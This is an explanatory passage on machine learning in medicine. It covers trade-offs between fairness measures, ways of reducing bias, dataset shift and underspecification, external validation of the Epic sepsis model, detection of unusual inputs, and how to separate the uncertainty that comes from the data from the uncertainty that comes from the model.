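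The reply is persuasive about where the bias began, but it does not show that the data are the only place to fix it. A developer who decides against heavy pruning avoids the additional gap without collecting new photographs. Comparing models can also reveal where the data are thin. Hooker and colleagues examined the images on which compressed and uncompressed models disagreed, and found that the uncompressed models classified only about half of them correctly. Groups that were rare in the training data were over-represented among these images. An auditor can start with these images without knowing anyone's age or sex, which partly gets around the shortage of demographic labels that makes data repairs hard.

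### Three measures of fairness

These studies measure bias in different ways. One compares how ill people in different groups are at the same score, and another compares the groups' error rates. A system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Three kinds are especially common.

Equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity, require a system to flag the same share of each group. Equal error rates require it to miss the same share of the ill in each group and to raise false alarms for the same share of the healthy. Calibration within groups requires a score to match the frequency of illness in each group, so that about 30% of the people who score 0.3 are ill in both group A and group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use this definition. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate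 impact*, uses a weaker one, under which the frequencies in the two groups must match each other but not necessarily the score.

For a system that only gives alarms, Chouldechova also defines predictive parity, which requires the same share of alarms to be correct in each group. The table applies these measures to the triage example.

| Measure (from the invented counts) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
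| Selection rate: patients with an alarm | 16% | 32% |
| Ill patients missed | 20% | 20% |
| False alarm rate among the healthy | 8.9% | 20% |
| Alarms that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Patients without an alarm who are ill | 2.4% | 5.9% |

The model satisfies predictive parity but is not calibrated within groups, because a patient without an alarm is more than twice as likely to have pneumonia in group B as in group A. If the hospital sends home patients without an alarm, this difference may well matter more than the alarms.

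Equal selection rates make little sense here. Flagging only 16% of group B would limit the hospital to 320 alarms in that group. If half were correct, as now, it would find 160 of the 400 ill patients. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates better suited to employment or university admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions.

### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found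 that both claims were correct.

The formula given earlier for the share of alarms that are right shows how this is possible. Let v be that share, p the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Solving for f gives the equation that Chouldechova uses:

f = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − v)/v] · d

The middle term is the number of false alarms for every correct one. In the triage example it is 1 in both groups, so the false alarm rates are (0.1/0.9) × 0.8, or 8.9%, and (0.2/0.8) × 0.8, or 20%, as before. When v and d are the same in both groups, the false alarm rates differ only because the base rates do. In the Broward County data, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With these base rates, the formula gives a false alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, even if detection and the reliability of the ratings are equal. The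 observed ratio was larger, in part because COMPAS detected a greater share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white ones.

A hospital that wants to treat the two groups alike must therefore decide which inequality to accept. If group A stays as it is, the formula leaves three possibilities for group B:

| What the hospital makes equal | What differs in group B |
|---|---|
| Detection rate and share of alarms that are right | False alarm rate is 20% instead of 8.9% |
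| False alarm rate and share of alarms that are right | Detection rate is 36% instead of 80% |
| Detection rate and false alarm rate | 69% of alarms are right instead of 50% |

Most patients would probably prefer the last row. Group B would lose nothing, and its healthy members would get fewer than half as many false alarms. But the hospital cannot achieve this just by moving a threshold. It needs a better model for group B. In the triage example, the model finds the same share of ill people in both groups but raises many more false alarms in group B, which means it is worse at separating ill from healthy people there. This weakness is not visible in the two figures that made the model look even-handed, 80% and one half.

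Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores instead of alarms. They require calibration within groups, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people. Call these two averages x and y. In a calibrated group, the average score over everybody must equal the base rate, so

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y

and therefore y = [p/(1 − p)]·(1 − x). If two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if x is 1 and y is 0. Every ill person then gets a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. The only other way out is for the base rates to be equal. No cleverer algorithm can escape this result, and neither can a human judge or doctor who assigns the scores.

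Which inequality is worse depends on what happens to people as a result of their scores. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives defendants rated high-risk the longest penalty and all others the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false alarm rates multiplied by the gap between the longest and shortest penalties. When a high score leads to extra help, as in the health programme, missed cases are the greater worry.

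The mathematics also takes the recorded base rates as given. In criminal justice, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, "recidivism" usually means a future arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing rather than the defendants' behavior, and error rates calculated from those labels are distorted too. The cost software would likewise have passed a calibration test against its own target.

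### How much does approximate fairness help?

All these proofs concern exact equality, which few hospitals would insist on. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what happens if the groups' rates may differ by a few percentage points. They divided the possible values of the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of correct alarms into a fine grid, and counted the combinations that satisfied all three kinds of fairness. When they allowed a difference of ten percentage points instead of none, the count rose from 3,640 to 199,314.

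They also looked at real data on school exams, loans, diabetes, and employment and travel in New York. In 29 of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a group attribute, they could select people in a way that met all three criteria within a small margin. Two of the three failures involved Ukrainian exams with low base rates. In the German exam, for example, the rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. A similar difference between racial groups in New Yorkers' travel times was less of a problem because those base rates were closer to 50%.

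This is encouraging, but it shows only that fair selections exist. The researchers' program could use the true outcomes to choose people, and these are not available to a real model. Bell and colleagues leave open how a developer would find a suitable model. Their findings are consistent with the earlier proofs, because Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that approximate fairness is possible when base rates are approximately equal or predictions nearly perfect. Bell and colleagues add evidence that the base rates can be fairly far apart. With a margin of five points, there were often solutions for base rates that differed by ten points and sometimes by twenty.

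The triage example is one of the less favourable cases, since Bell and colleagues found much less room at base rates of 10% and 20% than at 40% and 50%. If the hospital tolerates differences of five points, it could let group B's detection rate fall to 75% and the share of correct alarms rise to 55%, but the false alarm rate would still be 15.3%, more than six points above group A's. A more accurate model would help. If 70% of alarms were right in both groups and the detection rate stayed at 80%, the false alarm rates would be 3.8% and 8.6%, just within the five-point margin.

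A healthy person in group B would still be 2.25 times as likely to get a false alarm. That ratio depends only on the base rates, as long as the detection rates and the shares of correct alarms are the same in both groups. A system can therefore seem approximately fair or not depending on whether one subtracts the two false alarm rates or divides them. Subtraction seems reasonable when false alarms are rare and lead to an extra look at an X-ray, but it is harder to defend when a false alarm leads to prison.

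### Mitigation before, during and after training

Developers can address bias before training by changing the data (pre-processing), during training by changing what the model optimises (in-processing), or after training by adjusting the model's outputs (post-processing).

Before training, a developer can resample the data, correct labels, or transform the features so that they reveal less about group membership, as *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes. Another common method is to give some examples more weight. If each X-ray from group B counts four times in the triage example, the two groups have equal influence on training. Researchers classify this as a change to the data, although the weights act through the training objective and correct a fault in how it averages over examples. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) found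 that how well such weights work depends on which measure of fairness the developer targets, as expected if the measures conflict.

In medicine, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that most work on deep learning has modified models or thresholds, with varying success, and has seldom tackled the data. They propose a measure based on learning curves, which show how performance changes as the number of training examples grows. This is promising because the curve can help distinguish between faults in the data. If performance for group B is still improving when the X-rays run out, more X-rays should help. If it has levelled off at a poor result, the hospital should check the labels or the target before paying for more images. The 84% reduction in the health-cost case shows how much a better target can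 achieve, though few biases will have a single cause so easy to change.

During training, the developer can add a penalty for unfairness to the objective. In the notation used earlier, the program then minimises

R_emp(h) + λ·G(h)

where G(h) is the gap between the groups, for instance in their detection rates, and λ says how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce it. This approach has some of the best comparative evidence in its favour. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) presents a new method for changing the data, and its researchers compared it with two methods that act during training. The latter generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A result that goes against the researchers' own method is easier to believe than most, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise describes methods that act during training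 as typically achieving the best trade-off.

But the penalty does not help a hospital that has bought a finished product and cannot retrain it. It also reduces only the gap that the developer wrote into G. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* points out another advantage of working on the data, which is that a distributor can make a dataset fairer once, before release, and developers who know little about fairness can then train any model on it.

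Adjustments after training are the easiest to make. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* recommends them for systems already in use, because they require no retraining and no access to the model's workings. The usual adjustment is a separate threshold for each group, but a new threshold gives the model no new information about who is ill. The hospital in the triage example could lower group B's false alarm rate from 20% to 8.9% by cancelling five in nine of the group's alarms at random, but then only 142 of the 400 ill patients would have an alarm, instead of 320. Raising the threshold should miss fewer ill patients than cancelling at random, because it removes the alarms for the least suspicious X-rays first, but it would probably still miss more than before. The hospital would also have to record each patient's group and use it in the decision, which may raise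 legal problems, and reset the thresholds after a dataset shift.

How often people study or use these methods is a poor guide to how well they work. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that 45 covered adjustments after training, 33 covered changes to the data and 30 covered changes during training. By contrast, *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that methods that act during training were the most common, at 45%, in a sample of software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Projects on credit approval used all three kinds, but neither paper's count measures whether loan applicants were treated more fairly as a result.

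Some critics doubt that such methods deserve so much attention. *Bias in the Machine* argues that they encourage people to think of fairness as something an engineer can compute, while the institutions around the software stay the same. The health-cost case partly supports this objection. Changing the algorithm's target can put sicker Black patients into the care programme, but it does not by itself change why the health system was spending $1,801 a year less on them than on equally ill white patients.

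## What happens when cases in use differ from the training data?

Every figure in the triage example, including the fairness measures, describes one set of 10,000 patients. If the hospital's patients change, the figures can change too, even if the model stays the same. The harm from such a dataset shift, and what the hospital can do about it, depend on what has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of an outcome given a particular input, P(Y|X), stays the same. If a model diagnoses illness from X-rays, X is the X-ray and Y is whether the patient is ill or healthy. Covariate shift would happen if the hospital began to X-ray many more elderly patients, as long as a given shadow on the lung still indicated the same probability of illness. A change of procedure can have a similar effect. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine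 Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of new screening rules that leave a model with fewer of the laboratory values it relies on.

In prior probability shift, the base rate P(Y) changes, but P(X|Y), how the X-rays of ill and healthy people look, stays the same. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes covariate and prior probability shift as easier to handle than dataset shift in general.

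Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and outcome. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted models of hospital occupancy in this way, because people with milder illness stayed away and those who came were at higher risk. In the triage example, a new disease that casts shadows like those of pneumonia would also cause concept drift.

Real changes often combine more than one type of shift. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement that P(Y|X) stay fixed in covariate shift, since an unmeasured factor can affect both the inputs and the outcome. If a hospital started to treat miners, dust in their lungs would change both how the X-rays look and what a shadow on them indicates.

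### When the base rate falls

Suppose an epidemic ends and pneumonia in group A falls from 10% to 2%, while the detection rate stays at 80% and the false alarm rate at 8.9%. Of the 8,000 patients, 160 are now ill, and 128 of them get an alarm. So do about 697 of the 7,840 healthy patients. The share of alarms that are right is

0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.089 × 0.98) = 15.5%

instead of 50%. A radiologist who used to find pneumonia behind every second alarm now finds it behind fewer than one in six, and may start to ignore them. Accuracy in group A meanwhile rises slightly, from 90% to 90.9%, because healthy patients are easier to get right and there are more of them.

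Each X-ray in this example is ordinary, so the change is visible only across many patients. An out-of-distribution input, such as a child's X-ray in a system for adults, can appear even when all the other cases are typical. A hospital therefore needs one kind of check that compares groups of patients over time and another that examines each image before anyone relies on the result.

### Misspecification and underspecification

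Covariate shift does more harm to a misspecified model, such as the earlier one that only adds up separate signs and so misjudges patients in whom two faint signs occur together. If few training patients have both signs, the model can fit nearly everyone else well and its errors will be rare. If patients with both signs become common, the errors multiply, even though the signs mean what they always did. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a correctly specified model with enough training data does not have this problem. For a misspecified one, developers can give each training example the weight

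w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

so that cases common in use count for more. This moves the model's best fit to where the patients are. It cannot help with patients of a kind that the training data lack altogether, because there is nothing to reweight.

Underspecification is a different problem. Many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use, and the test gives no reason to prefer one of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate

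β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2. Early case counts cannot separate the two, yet under the first pair about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak, and under the second less than 5%. In the researchers' own simulations, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on where the fitting program started.

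They then looked for the same effect in large models. They trained each model several times with the same data and method, usually changing only the random seed, a number that determines, for example, the starting values of the parameters. They confirmed that these versions did about equally well on ordinary test data, then gave them a stress test, which checks behaviour under a specific change that matters in use.

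Fifty models for recognising objects in photographs scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A hundred language models were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to. But the correlation between their answers and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some relied on gender stereotypes far more than others.

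The medical tasks gave similar but less dramatic results. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one. Ten models for skin conditions varied in their accuracy on particular skin types, though the variation was hard to explain by chance for only one type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

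In a study of acute kidney injury, researchers trained 15 models on the records of 703,782 American patients, varying the random seed and the type of network. They then shifted the records to another time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and became more uneven. Two models that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

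The team contrasts these results with structural mismatch, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. In one earlier study, a skin cancer model relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that fitted those data well would have relied on the ink, whatever its seed. To fix structural mismatch, a developer has to change the data or the task. Under underspecification, a good model may already be among the candidates, but the developer needs a further test to find it. This extra requirement need not reduce accuracy; a kidney model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. Averaging all the candidates is less reliable because some behave badly in new settings.

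The medical evidence establishes that the effect exists but gives little indication of how many patients it would harm. However, most of the experiments varied only the random seed, and developers make many other arbitrary choices, so the real range of behaviour is probably wider than the experiments found.

### Outside validation of the Epic sepsis model

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) concludes that held-out data alone cannot show that a medical model is acceptable, and points to external validation. The best-known example is a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a vendor of hospital software, sold the model, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

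The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh's team found 0.63. The model raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It still missed two-thirds of the patients who did.

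This was only partly a case of dataset shift. Epic had taken its labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a clinical definition and discarded scores recorded after the intervention. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Much of the gap may therefore come from the choice of label, as with the health-cost software.

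A later study found that the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Across external validations, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other models also scored lower and varied more in independent tests than in the company's own.

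In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table shows the results when each health system sets the threshold to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

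| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

On the same patients, version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. Version 2 was better at every site, but the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from local adjustment, because all four health systems had made local adjustments. Copying another hospital's threshold is risky. At MetroHealth's threshold of 35, Michigan would detect fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but a smaller share of correct alarms than Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

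Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits in another hospital network. With the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. The AUC was lower among patients whom nurses had triaged as more urgent, a group with far more sepsis. This is a reason to doubt the triage example's assumption that detection and false-alarm rates stay the same when the base rate changes, because a different base rate often means a different mix of patients.

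### Detecting a shift in the population

The most direct way to notice a shift is to track the model's errors. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes monitors that compare performance between periods and send an alert when errors exceed a set limit. Because these monitors need correct labels, which often arrive late, the review describes them as better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring. In the triage example, labels would be scarcest for patients for whom the model raised no alarm, the group that contains the missed cases.

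Other monitors use only unlabelled data. A hospital can compare this month's X-rays with the training images and test whether the distributions differ, but such tests also react to harmless changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that instead tracks disagreement between models, and proves that it seldom raises an alarm over shifts that do not reduce performance. No method that uses only unlabelled data can detect pure concept drift, in which the X-rays look the same as before but the correct diagnoses for them have changed.

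Alarms can be counted without labels, but a drop in their number can have more than one cause. When illness in group A falls from 10% to 2%, the number of alarms drops from 1,280 to about 825. It would drop just as far if illness stayed at 10% and the detection rate fell from 80% to 23%, but the system would then miss 615 ill patients, up from 160. A radiologist could help distinguish the two cases by reading 100 randomly chosen X-rays that raised no alarm. On average, fewer than one would show pneumonia in the first case, compared with eight or nine in the second.

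*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates tests for a shift in the data from tests for a loss of performance. The user sets a tolerance τ in advance, and the performance test checks for evidence of a drop larger than τ. Without a tolerance, a large hospital would eventually get a statistically significant result for a loss too small to matter.

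### Detecting a single strange input

Detectors of out-of-distribution inputs give each input a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examine two common families. One uses the model's confidence and flags inputs for which even the most probable answer has a low probability. The other uses the model's features, here meaning the internal numbers it computes just before its answer. A popular version measures the Mahalanobis distance

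d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where z stands for the features of the input, μ_c for their average in class c of the training data, and Σ for how they vary. A deviation counts for less in a direction in which the training data themselves vary widely.

Both confidence-based and feature-based methods can fail. Confidence is low for a borderline pneumonia case even when the case resembles the training data, and it can be high for an image of something absent from that data. Feature-based methods fail when training did not require the model to learn the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a model to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because training had not required the model to distinguish dogs from cats.

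In their tests on everyday photographs, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of ordinary images also accepted over 60% of the strange ones. If a detector did equally well in the triage example and 20 children's X-rays arrived among the 10,000 from adults, it would flag about 500 adults and at most eight children. Checking each patient's age in the file would work far better.

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment will fully repair these methods. Performance improves with model size, but slowly. Training on examples of strange inputs helps only if later ones resemble them, and in one experiment it reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on images with harmless changes such as noise. Disagreement within an ensemble, a sign of epistemic uncertainty (the model's lack of knowledge), also shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, even though strange inputs keep arriving.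 D'Amour and colleagues are more favourable to ensembles, citing earlier work in which ensembles detected such inputs effectively. Both positions could be right if ensembles catch many strange inputs but miss too many to be a dependable safeguard.

Recent medical tests support the more cautious view. *DIsoN* (2025) cites a benchmark on which many leading detectors failed to generalise to medical images. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that different scanner settings made predictions of cancer survival from CT scans less accurate, and that detectors designed for classification could miss the change.

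Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors and found that most were worse at detecting a foreign object if it looked unlike the part of the image that matters for the model's task. In skin photographs, they detected red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions, better than black or green ink. The AUC was on average 7.1 points lower for the dissimilar colours with feature-based detectors and 1.5 points lower with confidence-based ones. The likely reason is that colour differences mostly fall along directions in which the training data vary widely, and the formula for d(x) gives those directions little weight.

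The researchers also added small squares to chest X-rays. When the model was trained on normal images, in which the heart is bright, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect. Purple ink, one of the missed objects, reduced the skin model's accuracy by 20 points. Removing the colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the detection gap for several detectors, but a hospital would have to know in advance which kind of variation to remove.

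The data stored with an image file are a sensible first check, because they often include the scanner, the site and the patient's age. Image-based detectors are still useful for finding ink or stray objects in the picture, which the file data do not record. Whether the system should then pass a flagged case to a doctor is a separate decision.

### When to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

Recalibration changes the probabilities that a model states without changing how it ranks patients. It suits a change in the base rate. If p is the old rate and p′ the new one, the odds of illness for each X-ray change by the factor

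[p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)]

In group A this is (0.02/0.98) / (0.1/0.9), or about 0.18. An X-ray that used to indicate a 50% chance of pneumonia now indicates a 15.5% chance. The correction makes the scores accurate probabilities again, but it does not improve the model's ability to separate ill patients from healthy ones. If the hospital wants fewer false alarms, it must still raise the threshold and accept more misses, or improve the model.

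Retraining is appropriate when the images or their meaning have changed, as with a new scanner or a new disease. It requires recent cases with reliable labels, but the model's own alarms can affect the labels. Wong and colleagues note that sepsis alarms may prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that then count towards a sepsis label, which would make the model look more accurate. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the model's launch, which makes a large effect less likely. Retraining also produces just one of the many models that fit the data equally well, so the hospital should repeat all its stress tests, including those the old model passed.

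It makes sense to withdraw the model if its performance has fallen below the agreed limit and no correction is ready, or if the hospital cannot obtain the labels needed to measure performance. Keeping a poor model for another week does limited harm if its alarms only set the order in which a radiologist reads the X-rays. But if patients without an alarm go home unseen, the hospital should stop relying on the model as soon as it has good reason to suspect more missed cases.

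Singh drew a similar lesson from the 2021 study and called for models that hospitals can easily test and turn off. But a poor result does not always lead hospitals to withdraw a model. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 of the sepsis model, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report.

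## Can uncertainty in the data be told apart from the model's ignorance?

A model can estimate a patient's chance of pneumonia at 50% for two different reasons. The X-ray may be so unclear that experienced radiologists would disagree about it, or the training data may have contained too few similar patients. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the cases themselves, and epistemic if it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with weather forecasts. A forecaster may be sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from very little data.

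Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart is useful because they have different remedies. Collecting X-rays of other patients doesn't make an ambiguous X-ray any clearer. A sharper image or a blood test may settle the diagnosis, and if neither is available, a doctor has to judge. If the model lacks knowledge, another image of the same patient helps little, and the developers need more data on similar patients or a better model. The source of the uncertainty matters less to a doctor who must decide at once and can't use any of these remedies.

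Adding a feature to the data can reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two classes that overlap when only one feature is known and separate when a second is added. Epistemic uncertainty rises because the same number of examples has to cover a larger space. A hospital that adds a blood test to its X-ray model may therefore need data from more patients to train it.

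### The entropy decomposition

The usual way to separate the two uncertainties needs several predictions for the same patient. These can come from an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task. Each member states a probability p that the patient is ill, and its entropy measures how undecided that prediction is:

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 bits if p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. The decomposition is then

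total uncertainty = H(average of the predictions)

aleatoric part = average of the members' entropies

epistemic part = total − aleatoric

The epistemic part is known in information theory as mutual information. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes it as how much the predictions would change if one knew which parameters were correct. If all the members of an ensemble agree, knowing which one is right would not change the prediction, so the epistemic part is zero.

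The table applies the formulas to three invented patients.

| Patient | Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All say 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 2 | Half say 99%, half say 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 3 | 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% | 1 bit | 0.94 bits | 0.06 bits |

The average prediction is 50% for all three patients, so a doctor who saw only the average could not tell them apart. Patient 1 seems to need a better image. For patient 2, each member is almost certain, but half of them must be badly wrong, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to read such an X-ray. For patient 3, the formula attributes only 6% of the uncertainty to the models even though the members' predictions differ by up to 40 percentage points, so a low percentage does not mean that the members agree closely.

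### How to obtain several predictions

Bayesian methods treat the model's parameters as unknown. They begin with a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before training, and use the data to turn it into a posterior, which describes the values that remain plausible afterwards. Drawing many sets of parameters from the posterior gives many predictions for each patient. The exact calculation takes too much computation for large neural networks, so developers approximate it. The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the parameters that training found, while SWAG fits one to snapshots of the parameters saved during training. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time.

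An ensemble is simpler. Developers train the same kind of model several times from different random starting values, as in the underspecification experiments of D'Amour and colleagues. An ensemble of five models requires five training runs and five predictions per patient. Dropout and SWAG need only one training run, but both still require repeated predictions, and SWAG takes more storage. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, suggest dropout for developers who don't have the resources for an ensemble.

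In evidential methods, a single network outputs a distribution over probabilities in one pass. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it can do this with two numbers that act roughly like counts of evidence for and against illness. Outputs of 50 and 50 concentrate the distribution near 50%, while outputs of 1 and 1 spread it evenly from 0% to 100%. This takes little computing, but the estimates are harder to trust because a training label records only whether a patient was ill, not how widely the distribution should spread. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of epistemic estimates, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) cite analyses in which the spread depended heavily on regularisation, the settings that restrain a model during training. Such estimates can at best rank cases from more to less uncertain.

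### What the benchmarks found

If the two estimates measure different things, they should often disagree about which cases are most uncertain. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this with 19 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and on CIFAR-10, a smaller one. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution of predictions, so the researchers could apply the entropy decomposition to them. They measured the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

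On ImageNet, the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. An image with a high aleatoric estimate nearly always had a high epistemic estimate too, so the epistemic estimate added little information.

Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable part at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two estimates that they obtained separately instead of splitting one total. These were the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier and the Mahalanobis distance to the training data. The distance detected corrupted images better than any other method, but was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image. However, the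 researchers had trained this detector, unlike the others, on corruptions as severe as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the severity changed. The pair is therefore good evidence that low correlation is possible, but weaker evidence that a hospital could rely on these estimates.

This benchmark had no direct measure of the true uncertainties, so it scored epistemic estimates by whether they detected corrupted images and aleatoric ones by whether they matched disagreement among annotators. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, (2026) built datasets in which the true uncertainties are known. They took 13 real tables of data, kept the inputs, and replaced the outcomes with numbers generated by a random process they designed. Because they knew the process and the noise, they could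 calculate how uncertain an ideal observer would be after seeing the same training data. They varied the process, the noise and the coverage of the training data to create 312 tasks, and tested 17 methods on them.

The methods' aleatoric estimates correlated with the truth at 0.42 to 0.86, and their epistemic estimates at 0.16 to 0.69. Epistemic uncertainty is thus harder to estimate, although developers need it most when they decide what data to collect.

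The true values of the two kinds of uncertainty were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average when the researchers defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of functions that remain plausible given the data. Compared with this figure, many methods mixed the two up less than the 2024 results suggested. The estimates from ensembles of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true one, while those from one method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00. All the tasks involved predicting a number from a table, so the milder results may not apply to X-rays. Wizgall and colleagues also found that a method could separate its two estimates well and still get them wrong.

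They then checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair test of epistemic estimates. They trained the methods on white wines and used the estimates to pick out red ones. At first, the ranking of methods closely matched the ranking by true uncertainty. But most red wines lie far from the white ones, so they are easy to detect. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the two rankings no longer agreed. Success at spotting strange inputs, which the 2024 benchmark used as its test, may therefore be a poor measure of how well a method estimates epistemic uncertainty in general.

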